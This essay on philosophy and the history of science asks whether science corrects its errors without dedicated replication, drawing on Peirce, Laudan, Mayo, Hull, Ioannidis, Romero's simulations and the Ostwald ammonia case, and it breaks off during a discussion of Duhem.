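# Whether Science Corrects Itself Without Dedicated Replication

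## What it means to say that science corrects itself

Self-correction is the idea that science finds and removes its own mistakes. A published result can be wrong through bad luck, a faulty instrument or fraud, but other scientists are free to test it, and sooner or later one of them will show that it's wrong. Many scientists also believe that nobody has to go looking for errors, because people who build on a false result will run into trouble and expose it.

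An editor once told the Science Surf blogger that if a paper contained real errors, later papers would correct them. R. Stephen Berry, a physical chemist, wrote that self-correction works "inevitably and inexorably" on anyone who wants to build on previous work. In the post *Is science self-correcting?*, the blogger disbelieves the editor and argues that people who notice an error will fail to get a correction into print, and that if they succeed, nobody will notice the correction.

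### The terms

To illustrate all the terms, suppose a laboratory reports that mice lacking a certain gene survive a virus that kills normal mice.

A *finding* is a claim about the world that a publication presents as supported by its evidence, in this case that losing the gene protects mice from the virus. A *dedicated replication* is a study done mainly to check whether an earlier finding holds. For example, a second laboratory might infect mice that lack the gene just to see whether they survive. The replication is *direct* if the laboratory repeats the original method as closely as it can, with the same strain of mouse and the same dose, and *conceptual* if it tests the same claim by a different method, such as using a drug to switch the gene off in adult mice. *Downstream use* is later work that relies on a finding for a purpose other than checking it. A company that designs an antiviral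 medicine around the gene is using the finding, and may learn that it is false without having set out to test it.

*Correction of belief* happens when researchers in the field stop relying on a false finding, as when virologists drop a gene from their grant proposals. *Correction of the record* happens when the journal retracts, amends or marks the paper, so that a student who finds it also finds the warning.

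Scientists can stop believing a finding while the published paper stays unchanged. For *Self-correction in science*, Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed 60 members of the board of reviewing editors at the journal *Science*. One of them, a parasitologist, had challenged a paper that he thought made no biological sense. His team repeated the experiment directly, failed to get the result, and needed two years to publish the failure. The journal neither retracted nor corrected the original. Next time, he said, he would "go the usual way of self-correcting science" and keep testing his own hypothesis with other experiments. An immunologist on the board said that the community usually forgets an irreproducible finding, and nobody takes the time to call it wrong. Peterson and Panofsky call this organic self-correction, to distinguish it from the formal kind, which changes the published paper.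 Organic self-correction spreads through conversation, so it helps people with the right contacts but not a doctor who comes across the paper ten years later.

### Three claims under one name

The version of the thesis that allows the most time is that someone eventually corrects every error, which is close to what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in the nineteenth century. It sets no deadline, so an error that has stood for a hundred years counts against it only if nobody can correct it any more. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, thinks that the means of checking are constantly being lost, since very little of the raw data behind twenty-year-old papers survives and most new papers are published without theirs. This does not quite refute the thesis, because a new experiment can contradict an old one whose data have vanished. But he also points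 out that nobody knows how long one would have to wait to be 90% or 95% sure of an improvement, so the thesis is little use to someone deciding whether to take a drug.

A more practical version is that scientists correct every error that matters. The reasoning is that a false finding does no damage if nobody relies on it, and if many people do, their work will go wrong and expose the error. This claim is testable only if "matters" is defined independently of whether the error was corrected, for example by patients treated, money spent or papers built on the finding. Otherwise a defender can say that any uncorrected error cannot have mattered. Evidence against the claim would then be a false finding that many people relied on for years without noticing the error. The Scientific American opinion article *When Scientists Don't Correct Errors, Misinformation and Deadly Consequences Can Follow*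 describes a possible example. After a government investigation found that the neuroscientist Eliezer Masliah had committed misconduct, a news report in *Science* listed as many as 132 suspect papers from 1997 to 2023, several of them influential in drug development and in research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The findings in these papers are not necessarily false, but the people who built on the earliest ones had a quarter of a century to notice a problem.

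Some findings matter mostly outside science, where the people who use them may be unable to notice errors. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth declines once a country's debt passes 90% of its gross domestic product, and politicians in many countries cited them in support of austerity. A government that cut spending and then saw weak growth could explain it in many ways without suspecting the finding. The errors came to light because independent researchers deliberately checked the calculations. They found serious mistakes, including the omission of data from five countries, and after correction average growth at high debt was positive. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake but maintained that their main findings held.

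For patients and governments, self-correction needs to mean that scientists correct errors soon enough to prevent serious harm. One counterexample refutes this as a universal claim, and the same article describes one. Early in the nineteenth century, physicians who had sampled badly came to believe that many healthy infants had enlarged thymus glands, and that these glands caused sudden death by blocking the windpipe. Doctors later irradiated thousands of children to shrink the glands. The article puts the resulting deaths from cancer at over 10,000. Physicians recognized the error in the 1940s, and the National Cancer Institute began a national campaign to warn people in 1977. Doctors had been using the finding all along, but almost every treatment must have looked like a success, because a healthy infant would nearly always have lived without the radiation too and the cancers appeared years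 later. It is reasonable to believe the weaker claim that scientists usually correct errors soon enough, but supporting it requires a count of cases rather than a few famous examples on either side.

### The case for relying on use

In *Science as a Process* (1988), which treats the development of science as a kind of evolution, the philosopher David Hull built a theory around the working scientist's confidence. He described the mechanism more briefly in a later essay, *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically* (1996). He argued that scientists want credit from one another, and that the credit that counts comes when colleagues use their results. Colleagues do this "almost always without testing" the results, because checking everything first would make science extremely slow. Hull thought the risk was acceptable because theories tie results together, so an error in one place is very likely to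 produce wrong results elsewhere. Scientists whose own research starts to go wrong look for the cause. If they trace it to a colleague's paper, that colleague is in real trouble and can be blamed through the same citation that gave credit for the result.

In Hull's account, scientists check what bears on their own work because their careers depend on it, and authors who know this take care over what they publish. Nobody has to be public-spirited, but the system works only while individual and group interests coincide, and Hull expected commercial money to strain it.

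The interviews with the *Science* editors support his description of how scientists behave. "We'd never replicate it for the purpose of replicating it," a biochemist told Peterson and Panofsky. A plant biologist said he takes published work as true and repeats an experiment only when it becomes relevant to his own research. These are senior people describing their own habits, and fewer than a third of the 189 board members gave an interview, but their answers agree on this point across very different fields.

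Jared Horvath, then a doctoral candidate in cognitive neuroscience, went further in Scientific American's *The Replication Myth*, arguing that replication never drove scientific progress. Marin Mersenne could not match the precision that Galileo reported for balls rolling down a board, and suspected him of inventing the experiment. More than a century after John Dalton reported simple ratios from mixing gases over water, J. R. Partington found them almost impossible to reproduce. Felix Ehrenhaft repeated Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge and saw so much variation that he took it as support for fractional charges. Physics and chemistry advanced anyway because the ideas were useful. Horvath's modern example is sildenafil, which Pfizer developed for heart conditions, shelved over side effects, and then sold as Viagra.

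This is a good argument against requiring every result to be perfect before publication, but a much weaker argument about errors. Horvath could pick Galileo, Dalton and Millikan because everyone now knows they were right about the main point. Their cases show that a true idea can survive poor data, but not whether a false idea gets found out. Sildenafil doesn't show this either, since the side effect was real. Horvath grants that his picture of science includes dead ends, misused time and wasted money.

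### The case against

Use exposes an error only if someone uses the finding, the use fails visibly, someone traces the failure to the finding, and someone makes that public. Hull's account depends heavily on the tracing. In some fields this is safe. A condensed matter physicist told Peterson and Panofsky that techniques are standard and that any group's result should turn up in another laboratory within six months; if an interesting result does not, people discard it. Where animals, cells and skills differ between laboratories, a failure could have many causes. An endocrinologist on the same board said that about half the time a published finding does not work robustly enough in his laboratory to be worth following up. If the finding would be very useful, he may have his people try six or seven times before he drops it, but he does not conclude that the paper was wrong. He guessed that, with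 full effort, he might still fail to reproduce 10% or 20% of findings.

Whether later work tests earlier work also depends on whether it borrows a method or a finding. *On the poor reproducibility of psychology studies* (2015), a post on a biologist's blog, Why Evolution Is True, observes that anyone who wants to use a new gene-replacement method must first get other people's protocols working, which tests the method. Scientists in ecology and evolutionary biology seldom repeat significant findings when they build on them. A later paper can use a finding as support simply by citing it in the introduction.

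Ioannidis also disputes Hull's account of the incentives. Hull held that scientists get little credit for repeating an experiment but do get credit for catching a mistake, especially in a popular area. Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist looking at psychology, says that people who replicate have low status and that those who criticize are sometimes penalized. But he grants that refutations attract researchers when the original drew a lot of attention and the refutation is quick and easy, as in studies that link a gene to a disease. So both expect correction where a finding is famous and easy to test. They disagree about findings that are hard to test or that few people care about, and most findings are surely of that sort.

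He also argues that progress does not show that science is efficient, in reply to people who cite computers, aircraft and longer lives as proof that the system works. The number of correct results can grow while the number of wrong ones grows even faster. Some of the progress may also not be due to the science credited with it, since hygiene and housing may have done more for life expectancy than medicine has.

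*Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (Stroebe, Postmes and Spears, 2012) examined how scientific frauds had come to light, using a convenience sample (cases that came to hand, not a random draw). It appeared after the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who had fabricated data. Whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of the frauds in the sample. This counts against the expectation that failed replications will expose fraud, but not conclusively, because the sample can contain only frauds that somebody exposed publicly. It can't show how often scientists tried a fabricated result, failed and moved on. A medical researcher whom Peterson and Panofsky interviewed had been in roughly this position as a young postdoc. He concluded that he was incompetent because a prolific rival in cancer genetics, who turned out to have been falsifying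 data, kept beating him to results.

### How rare dedicated replication is

All this would matter less if scientists often checked each other's work deliberately. Ioannidis takes his figure from Makel, Plucker and Hegarty, who in 2012 searched the papers that the 100 most-cited psychology journals had published since 1900. By their estimate, 1.07% were replications. Only 18% of these replications included a direct replication, or about two papers in every thousand published, and only 47% were by entirely different investigators from the original ones. Their search may have missed some, and replications had recently become more common, but Ioannidis doubted that the true share exceeded 5%. The estimate predates the mass replication projects that psychologists organized later in the decade, so it describes the literature those projects set out to test and doesn't cover what psychologists have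 done since.

Ioannidis combined this low rate with a guess about how many findings are false. The table shows his rough estimates of the share of all claimed discoveries in psychology that falls into each category.

| | Replication gives the right answer | Replication gives the wrong answer | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original finding true | Optimal: 1% at most | False nonreplication: far below 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
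| Original finding false | Self-correcting: 1% at most | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

The 53% comes from a calculation by Pashler and Harris. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If a study has a 35% chance of detecting a real effect, they detect 35. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also pass, so 45 of the 80 positive results, or 56%, are false. Subtracting the roughly 3% that someone has tried to replicate leaves 53%. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that one hypothesis in ten is true. If half were true, only 12.5% of the positive results would be false. Ioannidis himself gives a range of 30% to 95% for unchallenged fallacies, with the top of the range applying to areas where bias makes the problem worse.

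In the table, "no replication" means only that nobody has published one, which matters for Hull. A false finding that ten laboratories tried to use, could not get to work and abandoned without publishing anything would still count as an unchallenged fallacy, although the people closest to it had stopped believing it. On these figures, about 96 of every 100 claimed discoveries in psychology had no published replication, so if anything was correcting the false ones among them, it was mostly other researchers' attempts to use them. A count of published replications cannot show how often laboratories abandon a false finding in this way, or whether anyone outside them hears of it.

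## Peirce's argument that inquiry corrects itself

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) was an American philosopher and logician who trained as a chemist and worked as a scientist for nearly thirty years. He wanted to explain why people are right to trust induction, which means reasoning from what they have observed to what they haven't, even though it often misleads them. He argued that an inductive conclusion may be wrong at any given stage, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error". *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2005) quotes this line and defends the argument, which philosophers call Peirce's self-correcting thesis.

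In an 1866 lecture, partly reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Information = Comprehension × Extension • Selection 6* (2016), Peirce was already arguing that false conclusions oppose and cancel one another, while the slight tendency towards truth always pulls the same way and builds up with experience. The weakness in this argument is that if something pushes many false conclusions in the same direction, they build up just as the truth does instead of cancelling.

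### Drawing beans from a bag

In the lecture manuscript *MS 473-474* (1903), Peirce imagined a bag holding two kinds of beans. Someone draws a sample, finds that about a tenth of it is of one kind, and infers that about a tenth of the whole bag is too. This is quantitative induction, which estimates a proportion from a sample. Peirce added the condition that either the ratio is right or more experiments of the same sort will correct it.

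The mathematics supports Peirce's argument. Suppose 60% of the beans in a very large bag are white and every bean is equally likely to be drawn. The standard error, the typical distance between the share of white beans in a sample and the true share, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of draws. With p = 0.6, it is about 0.05 at 100 draws and 0.005 at 10,000. Someone whose first handful is 48% white will get closer to 60% by continuing to draw, without having to suspect that the handful was unlucky. Progress is slow, though, since ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many draws.

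Now suppose the white beans are bigger, so a hand reaching into the bag is twice as likely to pick any given white bean as any given black one. The expected share of white beans in the sample is then (2 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.75. The table shows where 95% of samples would fall.

| Draws | Fair draw | White beans twice as likely to come out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
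| 10,000 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.599 to 0.601 | 0.749 to 0.751 |

The biased sampler also converges, but on the wrong number, and repeating the same method makes the answer more precise without reducing the error. A milder bias is in some ways worse. If white beans are only 10% more likely to be drawn, the sample settles at about 0.62. With 100 draws this bias is half a standard error and hardly matters, but with 10,000 draws it is nearly five standard errors, so the larger study's result would exclude the true value with high confidence.

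### Peirce's two rules

Peirce's theory of induction includes two rules that he said people very frequently violate. The sample must be at least approximately random, and the investigator must choose in advance which property to test. He called the second rule predesignation.

Mayo gives an example of what goes wrong without predesignation. Researchers who want to demonstrate the benefits of hormone replacement therapy compare treated and untreated women on 20 factors, pick the one on which the treated women look best, and test only that one at the usual 5% level. If the therapy does nothing and the factors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, but the researchers report a 5% risk of a false alarm. Random sampling of the women would not remove this bias, because it comes from how the researchers chose what to test.

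Peirce thought an induction can survive a small departure from randomness. He considered a population in which some members are twice as likely as others to enter the sample, and Mayo quotes his conclusion that this makes the estimated ratio less definite without necessarily destroying the argument. In the bean example, someone who finds 75% white, and suspects that one colour might be up to twice as easy to pick but doesn't know which, can still infer that the true share lies between 60% and 86%. Peirce added that the estimate loses less precision when the ratio is close to 0 or 1. If the sample is 98% white, the same suspicion leaves a range of only 96% to 99%.

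His second safeguard was to take another sample by a different method. Someone who worries that groping in the bag gives a biased sample can pour beans from a hole in the bottom. Pouring may be biased too, but probably in a different way, so if both methods give nearly the same ratio, it is probably near the truth. The safeguard fails if both methods favour white beans. A direct replication that repeats the groping will also repeat its bias, which a conceptual replication might expose by using a different method. Peirce called this tendency of induction to correct itself "the marvel of it", but he also warned against relying on it so much that one stops trying to sample at random.

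### Testing a theory

In what Peirce called qualitative induction, a scientist derives predictions from a theory and checks whether they come true. Peirce and Joseph Jastrow did this with a theory about weight. Psychologists had supposed that people cannot tell which of two objects is heavier when the difference is below some minimum. If so, people comparing two nearly equal weights should be right exactly half the time. Peirce and Jastrow found that the chance of a right answer differed from one half however close the weights were, so the theory was false.

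Peirce held that a successful prediction supports a theory to the extent that the predicted result would have been surprising without the theory. Predicting a new kind of phenomenon therefore counts for more than predicting that a familiar one will continue. He called this kind of induction qualitative because we usually can't put a number on the surprise.

He also claimed much less for testing theories by their predictions than for sampling. In the 1903 lecture he said that sampling keeps correcting its own estimate and approaches the truth indefinitely. Someone who tests theories by their predictions may sometimes be deceived, but will get "an early warning of the danger of my theory's breaking down". Such a warning is useful, but it doesn't show that the theories will converge on the truth.

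Peirce ranked crude induction, or the "pooh-pooh argument", below both. In it, someone believes a claim because they know of no contrary case. *MS 841* (1908) describes it as the weakest of arguments, "liable to be demolished in a moment". Peirce thought people cannot do without it in ordinary life, but he refused to count it as science. A researcher who trusts a published finding because nobody has reported trouble with it reasons this way. As Mayo explains, the absence of contrary evidence is good evidence for a claim only if contrary evidence would probably have been found had the claim been false.

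### Laudan's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote in 1978 that no part of Peirce's philosophy of science had drawn more severe criticism, even from sympathetic readers, than his claim that inquiry corrects itself. The best-known critic is Larry Laudan, whose essay first appeared in 1973 and again as a chapter of a 1981 book. Laudan (1981), *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, places Peirce in a nineteenth-century tradition of thinking about scientific method that Laudan said nobody had noticed before. Laudan argued that Peirce justified the tradition's claim only for an easy case.

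Estimating a proportion is the easy case because the investigator has a rule for replacing a wrong answer. When the next handful shows that the old ratio was off, adding it to the earlier ones gives a new ratio that is likely to be better. Theories have no such rule. Peirce and Jastrow's experiment refuted the threshold, but nobody could use its data to calculate the correct account of how people perceive weight. Someone had to think of one, and nothing guarantees that the next idea will be closer to the truth than the last. Laudan complains that Peirce argued for self-correction in proportions and then extended the conclusion to theories, the case people wanted to know about.

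According to Mayo, Laudan also identified a weaker thesis, in which scientists don't need a method for finding better theories. They only need to be able to tell unambiguously whether a proposed alternative is closer to the truth than the refuted theory. This thesis is easier to believe, but scientists must still wait for someone to propose the alternative.

Peirce's own texts give Laudan a good deal of support. In the 1903 lecture he said that induction is merely "the process of appraising a theory already proposed", and that all new ideas come from abduction, his term for forming hypotheses. In another manuscript from the same series, *MS 475-476* (1903), he recalled an earlier paper in which he had said that inductive reasoning only evaluates a ratio approximately, and that how scientists arrive at new conceptions belongs to a different branch of logic, which he had left untouched.

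Peirce later answered that the parts of inquiry correct errors together. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, traces the change. In his earlier papers, Peirce claimed self-correction only for induction. By 1898 he attributed it to every type of inquiry, and from 1903 he held that abduction, deduction and induction, used persistently and together, would lead from any starting belief to the truth. Bakalis defends this view with the history of the chemical revolution, in which Antoine Lavoisier went through four successive hypotheses on the way to the oxygen theory, which replaced the theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. *Inductive Fallibilism* also appeals to history, describing sciences as passing through stages in which later results correct earlier falsehoods.

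History can show that scientists have often found better theories, but it's weaker evidence that they always will, because historians can only list the errors that somebody eventually noticed. The oxygen theory also needed someone to think of it, so the example doesn't answer Laudan's point about the missing rule. Some critics reject Peirce's argument even in the easy case. *Peirce's Defense of the Scientific Method of Inquiry*, a 1985 Vanderbilt dissertation, concludes that problems in his theory of quantitative induction undermine the whole defence.

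Laudan's objection matters less for ordinary findings than for grand theories. If virologists learn that losing a certain gene does not protect mice after all, they can stop relying on the finding at once, without a true account of the virus to replace it. For such findings, the important question is whether scientists will detect the error, which is the main subject of Mayo's reply.

### Mayo's reply

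Mayo thinks the critics have misread what Peirce meant by the long run. They picture one sample growing without limit while the estimate approaches the truth. On her reading, the long run is a way to judge a test by how often it would give the wrong answer if the same experiment were repeated many times with the same sample size. A test that would rarely be wrong in those imagined repetitions can be trusted in the single case at hand.

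She illustrates this with body weight. Someone weighs himself before and after some period on ten stable, well-calibrated scales, and none shows an appreciable change. He can infer that he has gained no weight, within the limits of the scales' sensitivity, because ten such scales would be very unlikely to miss a real gain. Using more scales would bring the average closer to his true weight, but the inference isn't justified by that.

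Mayo derives her central concept, the severe test, from this. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the procedure would very probably have produced worse agreement had the hypothesis been false. Her example is a set of large randomised trials which found, at the 0.001 significance level, that hormone replacement therapy raised the risk of breast cancer. If the therapy had no such effect, a difference that large would turn up about once in a thousand trials, so the claim that it raises the risk passes with a severity of 0.999. If the result was nevertheless due to chance, further trials would rarely repeat it, and the error would come to light. In the memory example, with its 20 factors and one convenient choice, the severity is only about 0.36.

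Severe testing also covers the assumptions behind the data. Peirce observed that anyone who builds a mortality table from a census soon discovers that the ages are wrong, because far more men report being 21 than 20. People who misstate their age usually give a round number, so this excess must have another cause, which is that men under 21 like to say they are 21. A statistician who understands this can estimate how many of the reported 21-year-olds are really 20 and count them as 20. Astronomers likewise combine shaky observations of a star into a catalogue position far more accurate than any single observation. Peirce concluded that induction corrects its premises as well as its conclusions, and Mayo argues that his critics overlooked this.

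The census partly answers Laudan, because discovering the error also showed how to correct it. But this worked because the error was of a familiar kind with a known cause. Scientists learn to recognize such errors and deal with them, which helps when a new problem resembles an old one. Knowledge of past errors would not have led an eighteenth-century chemist to replace phlogiston with oxygen.

Mayo's reply mostly succeeds in showing that methods exist which would expose a mistake with high probability, at least for ordinary findings as specific as "this drug raises the risk of cancer", where it's clear what would happen if the claim were false. The reply is weaker for broad theories, which can be false in ways that nobody has imagined, because a test is severe only against the errors it would have caught.

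The further conclusion that science corrects itself is harder to reach. Mayo writes that an experimental test that cannot probe a claim severely does not count as scientific induction. This protects the thesis partly by definition, since a careless or underpowered study no longer counts against it, and journals are full of such studies. Pashler and Harris assumed a 35% chance of detecting a real effect. A repetition with that chance would fail nearly two times in three even if the original finding were true, so a failure would be weak evidence against it. An analysis of method cannot settle whether scientists in a given field run severe tests and publish what they find.

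### Romero's simulated communities

The philosopher of science Felipe Romero took up that question in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?* (2016). In his computer simulations, scientific communities correct errors through replication followed by meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one estimate. He found that the same statistical methods may or may not lead to the right answer, depending on how the community is organised. Romero names three conditions that matter: whether researchers have enough resources, whether they are biased towards a particular result, and which results publication norms allow.

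In *Scientific self-correction*, Romero and Sprenger (2020) reused the model to compare two schools of statistics, and their results show how much each condition matters. They simulated experiments comparing two groups, where the true effect was either zero or 0.41 standard deviations, a typical size in behavioural research. Well-funded laboratories had 156 people in each group, enough to detect the real effect 95% of the time, and poorly funded ones had 36, enough to detect it 40% of the time. In some runs biased researchers suppressed every result in the unexpected direction, and in some journals published only statistically significant results. The table gives the pooled estimate after 25 published experiments under conventional significance testing.

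| True effect | People per group | Results in the unexpected direction | Non-significant results | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 36 or 156 | Published or suppressed | Published | Accurate |
| 0 | 36 or 156 | Published | Published | Accurate |
| 0.41 | 36 | Published or suppressed | Suppressed | About 0.65 |
| 0 | 156 | Suppressed | Suppressed | About 0.25 |
| 0 | 36 | Suppressed | Suppressed | About 0.55 |

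The result in the third row can occur without dishonesty. With 36 people per group, a result is significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.47, so a true effect of 0.41 can be published only when a study overestimates it. In the last row, researchers end up believing in a medium-sized effect that doesn't exist. If there is no real effect, only about one experiment in forty will be both significant and in the expected direction, so 25 published successes imply roughly 1,000 experiments. The evidence that would correct the error exists, but nearly all of it is unpublished.

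This is the same problem as the biased bag, with the published literature as the sample. More replications under the same rules would only make the estimate settle more firmly at 0.55. Peirce considered a similar case, in which a devil looks at each card before it's turned over and influences how a gambler bets. He was willing to assume that no such power interferes, and thought that induction would detect one unless its influence were overwhelming. But authors and editors who see a result before deciding whether to publish it have that kind of power.

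The error is fairly easy to prevent in the model. Once journals publish 20% to 30% of the non-significant results, the conventional estimates become about as accurate as the Bayesian ones that Romero and Sprenger favour. A Bayesian analysis distinguishes strong evidence of no effect from inconclusive evidence. If journals suppress only the inconclusive results, the pooled estimate when there is no effect is only weakly positive, even with small groups and biased researchers. This advantage depends on journals publishing strong evidence of no effect, and Romero and Sprenger admit that journals might treat such studies as failures and suppress them too.

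Because these are simulations, they cannot show how many real fields match the last row, but they do show that Peirce's conclusion doesn't follow from good statistical method alone. Romero and Sprenger chose exact replication of a single experiment because it's the simplest case, and they argue that if correction can fail there, the claim that science in general corrects itself is highly implausible. Their model also favors correction in one respect, since its communities keep replicating the same experiment, which real psychologists have seldom done.

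Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman (2018), in *Self-Correction in Science*, object that Romero misunderstands self-correction. They argue that science can correct itself if scientists share a norm of seeking the truth and keep developing new methods of inference. This is plausible, since a statistician who suspects that null results have gone unpublished can look for signs of this and adjust for it. But their defense adds two more conditions to the thesis, and a field may fail to meet one or both.

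### How long, and by whom

Peirce set no deadline for correction. In 1905 he promised only that induction will correct any error it leads to "if it be persisted in long enough". According to Bakalis, the economist Malcolm Rutherford objected to colleagues who wanted to apply the thesis to social policy, because people must judge a policy within a few years and Peirce promised correction only in the indefinite long run. Peirce thought that deduction corrects its errors less surely and less quickly than induction. His example was an error in Euclid's *Elements* that nobody discovered for about two thousand years, until the development of non-Euclidean geometry. He added that once someone suspects an error in a proof, the whole world quickly agrees about it, so nearly all the delay comes before anyone is suspicious.

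Peirce also didn't say who would persist in the inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, he thought that no individual could hope to reach the final truth, and that people can seek it only for the community of philosophers. An unlimited community has time for every test, but any real laboratory must choose which to run, and repeating someone else's experiment takes months that could go into a new one. A community can therefore have all the methods needed to check a particular finding even though none of its members has a reason to use them.

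Romero's solution, proposed in a later paper, is to divide scientists into discovery researchers, who produce new findings, and confirmation researchers, who mainly replicate experiments, reproduce analyses and carry out meta-analyses. Confirmation researchers would have their own system of rewards, so their careers would not depend on getting positive results. If David Hull was right that scientists test one another's results by using them, many of these confirmation researchers would be unnecessary, but only where work built on a false finding would probably go wrong.

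## How using a result tests it: ammonia synthesis and the Schön affair

### Ostwald's ammonia

In 1898 the physicist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world would run short of food by about 1930. Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb, and natural fertilizers such as guano were running out. Air is 78% nitrogen, so Crookes asked chemists to combine that nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. Farmers could use ammonia as fertilizer and armies could turn it into explosives, so whoever succeeded would become very rich.

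Two years later Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, announced that he had synthesized ammonia with iron as the catalyst. He applied for a patent and offered the process to the German company BASF for a million marks. Paul von Hippel (2023) recounts what happened next in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, relying mainly on books by Dan Charles and Thomas Hager. BASF gave the process to a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, who got a couple of drops of ammonia at best before the reaction stopped. This made no sense, because the air could supply practically unlimited nitrogen. His managers sent him back to the lab, where he eventually found that the iron sometimes contained a little iron nitride, a compound of iron and nitrogen, which supplied the nitrogen in the ammonia. The reaction stopped when the nitride ran out.

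BASF told Ostwald that it couldn't license his process. He blamed the company for relying on a "newly hired, inexperienced, know-nothing chemist", but when BASF brought him in, he couldn't make it work either, and he withdrew the patent application. Bosch's explanation was strong because it accounted for why the first drops of ammonia appeared and why they stopped. If Bosch had reported only a failure, Ostwald's complaint about his inexperience would have been hard to answer.

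This is about as favourable a case as one could find, and BASF was not a typical user. It was deciding whether to spend a million marks, so it was willing to pay a chemist to find out why the process failed. Bosch's first attempt was an ordinary use of the finding, but his later laboratory work was much closer to a dedicated replication. BASF also didn't need to publish anything, because Ostwald could end the matter by withdrawing his application.

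Fritz Haber solved the problem nine years after Ostwald's announcement. Bosch reproduced Haber's experiment and spent the next few years scaling it up, and BASF opened the first ammonia factory in 1913. On the way to his solution, Haber had to correct a figure he had published in 1905 for the yield at equilibrium, the point at which ammonia breaks down as fast as it forms. The chemist Walther Nernst had a new theorem about heat that implied a lower yield, so he had the reaction measured again under pressure, and in 1907 he publicly told Haber that his figure was too high. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol repeated the measurement and got a lower figure, closer to Nernst's. This is roughly how David Hull thought science works. Nernst had no special interest in checking Haber, but Haber's figure conflicted with his own theorem.

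### Why chemistry corrected itself

Von Hippel's first explanation is that the chemistry had a practical use. BASF knew that Ostwald was eminent and would resent criticism, but it needed ammonia. Von Hippel thinks the same motive explains the quick end of cold fusion, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons's 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory apparatus. Within six months, other scientists had pointed out inconsistencies and several laboratories had reported that they couldn't replicate it. But those laboratories were mostly testing the claim deliberately, so cold fusion is better evidence that practical importance attracts checking than that use alone exposes errors.

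His second explanation is that chemists control their experiments closely. They're expected to state the temperature, pressure and catalyst. If another chemist uses the same ones and gets a different result, one of the two has made a mistake. By contrast, when an economic policy or a psychological intervention fails, its supporters can nearly always point to something unusual about the circumstances.

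One reader of the post objected that medicine is also a natural science and has been notoriously slow to correct itself. This is a good objection to the first explanation on its own. Practical use helps correct an error only if the user can see the result fail. The doctors who irradiated infants' thymus glands had a very practical purpose, but their treatment appeared to work.

Even in chemistry, using a false result can take years to expose it. After the First World War, Haber tried to pay Germany's reparations by extracting gold from seawater. An 1878 article had suggested a concentration of 65 micrograms per litre, and his laboratory developed several extraction methods, one of which would have been profitable at that level. In 1923 he went to sea on an ocean liner where his backers had fitted out a laboratory, and found less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he expected. A kilogram would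 have required more than 150 million cubic metres of water instead of about 15,000. Haber had used the published figure for years, but most of his work did not test whether it was true. Von Hippel says Haber should have confirmed the figure first, which would have been a dedicated replication.

### The four links as a formula

In the ammonia case, all four steps from a false finding to its exposure occurred. The finding was used, the use visibly failed, the failure was traced to the finding, and the error was made public. In Haber's search for gold, the failure became visible only after years of work.

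Let *v* be the chance that a use of a false finding fails visibly, *t* the chance that the user then traces the failure to the finding, and *p* the chance that someone who has traced it makes it public. One use exposes the finding with probability q = v × t × p. With *n* independent uses, the chance that none exposes it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose half of all uses fail visibly, users trace 40% of those failures to the finding, and one in ten of those users makes the failure public. None of these rates seems very low, but their product is q = 0.02. The table compares this with a case in which publication is twice as likely and with one like ammonia, where q is close to 1. The values are invented and don't describe any particular field.

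| Chance that one use exposes the error | After 1 use | After 5 uses | After 50 uses | After 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 10% | 64% | 87% |
| 0.04 (publication twice as likely) | 4% | 18% | 87% | 98% |
| 0.9 (similar to ammonia) | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At q = 0.02, a false finding must be used 35 times before it is more likely than not to have been exposed, so one that only five laboratories try to build on will probably go unexposed. The table also shows that doubling the chance of publication raises the chance of exposure about as much as doubling the number of users. A field could therefore expose many more errors without more experiments if researchers reported the failures they already have.

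Assuming that uses are independent overstates the chance of exposure. Suppose there's a 50% chance that everyone in a field accepts the same excuse for failing, such as a famously difficult technique, and nobody traces any failures. Otherwise, each user traces 80% of visible failures. The average is still 40%, but the chance of exposure after 100 uses falls from 87% to 49%, and more uses can't raise it above 50%. The formula also leaves out conversations between scientists, which help correction. Ten laboratories that can't explain their failures separately may become suspicious when they compare notes.

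### What a failed experiment refutes

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained in the early twentieth century why it is difficult to trace a failed prediction to its cause. A scientist can't derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, so an experiment can refute only a whole group of assumptions. To predict that Ostwald's process would make ammonia, Bosch had to assume that Ostwald was right, that the gases were pure, that the iron was the right kind, that the temperature was correct and that he had made no mistake himself. When the ammonia stopped, he could infer that at least one of these assumptions was false, but he couldn't work out which by logic alone.

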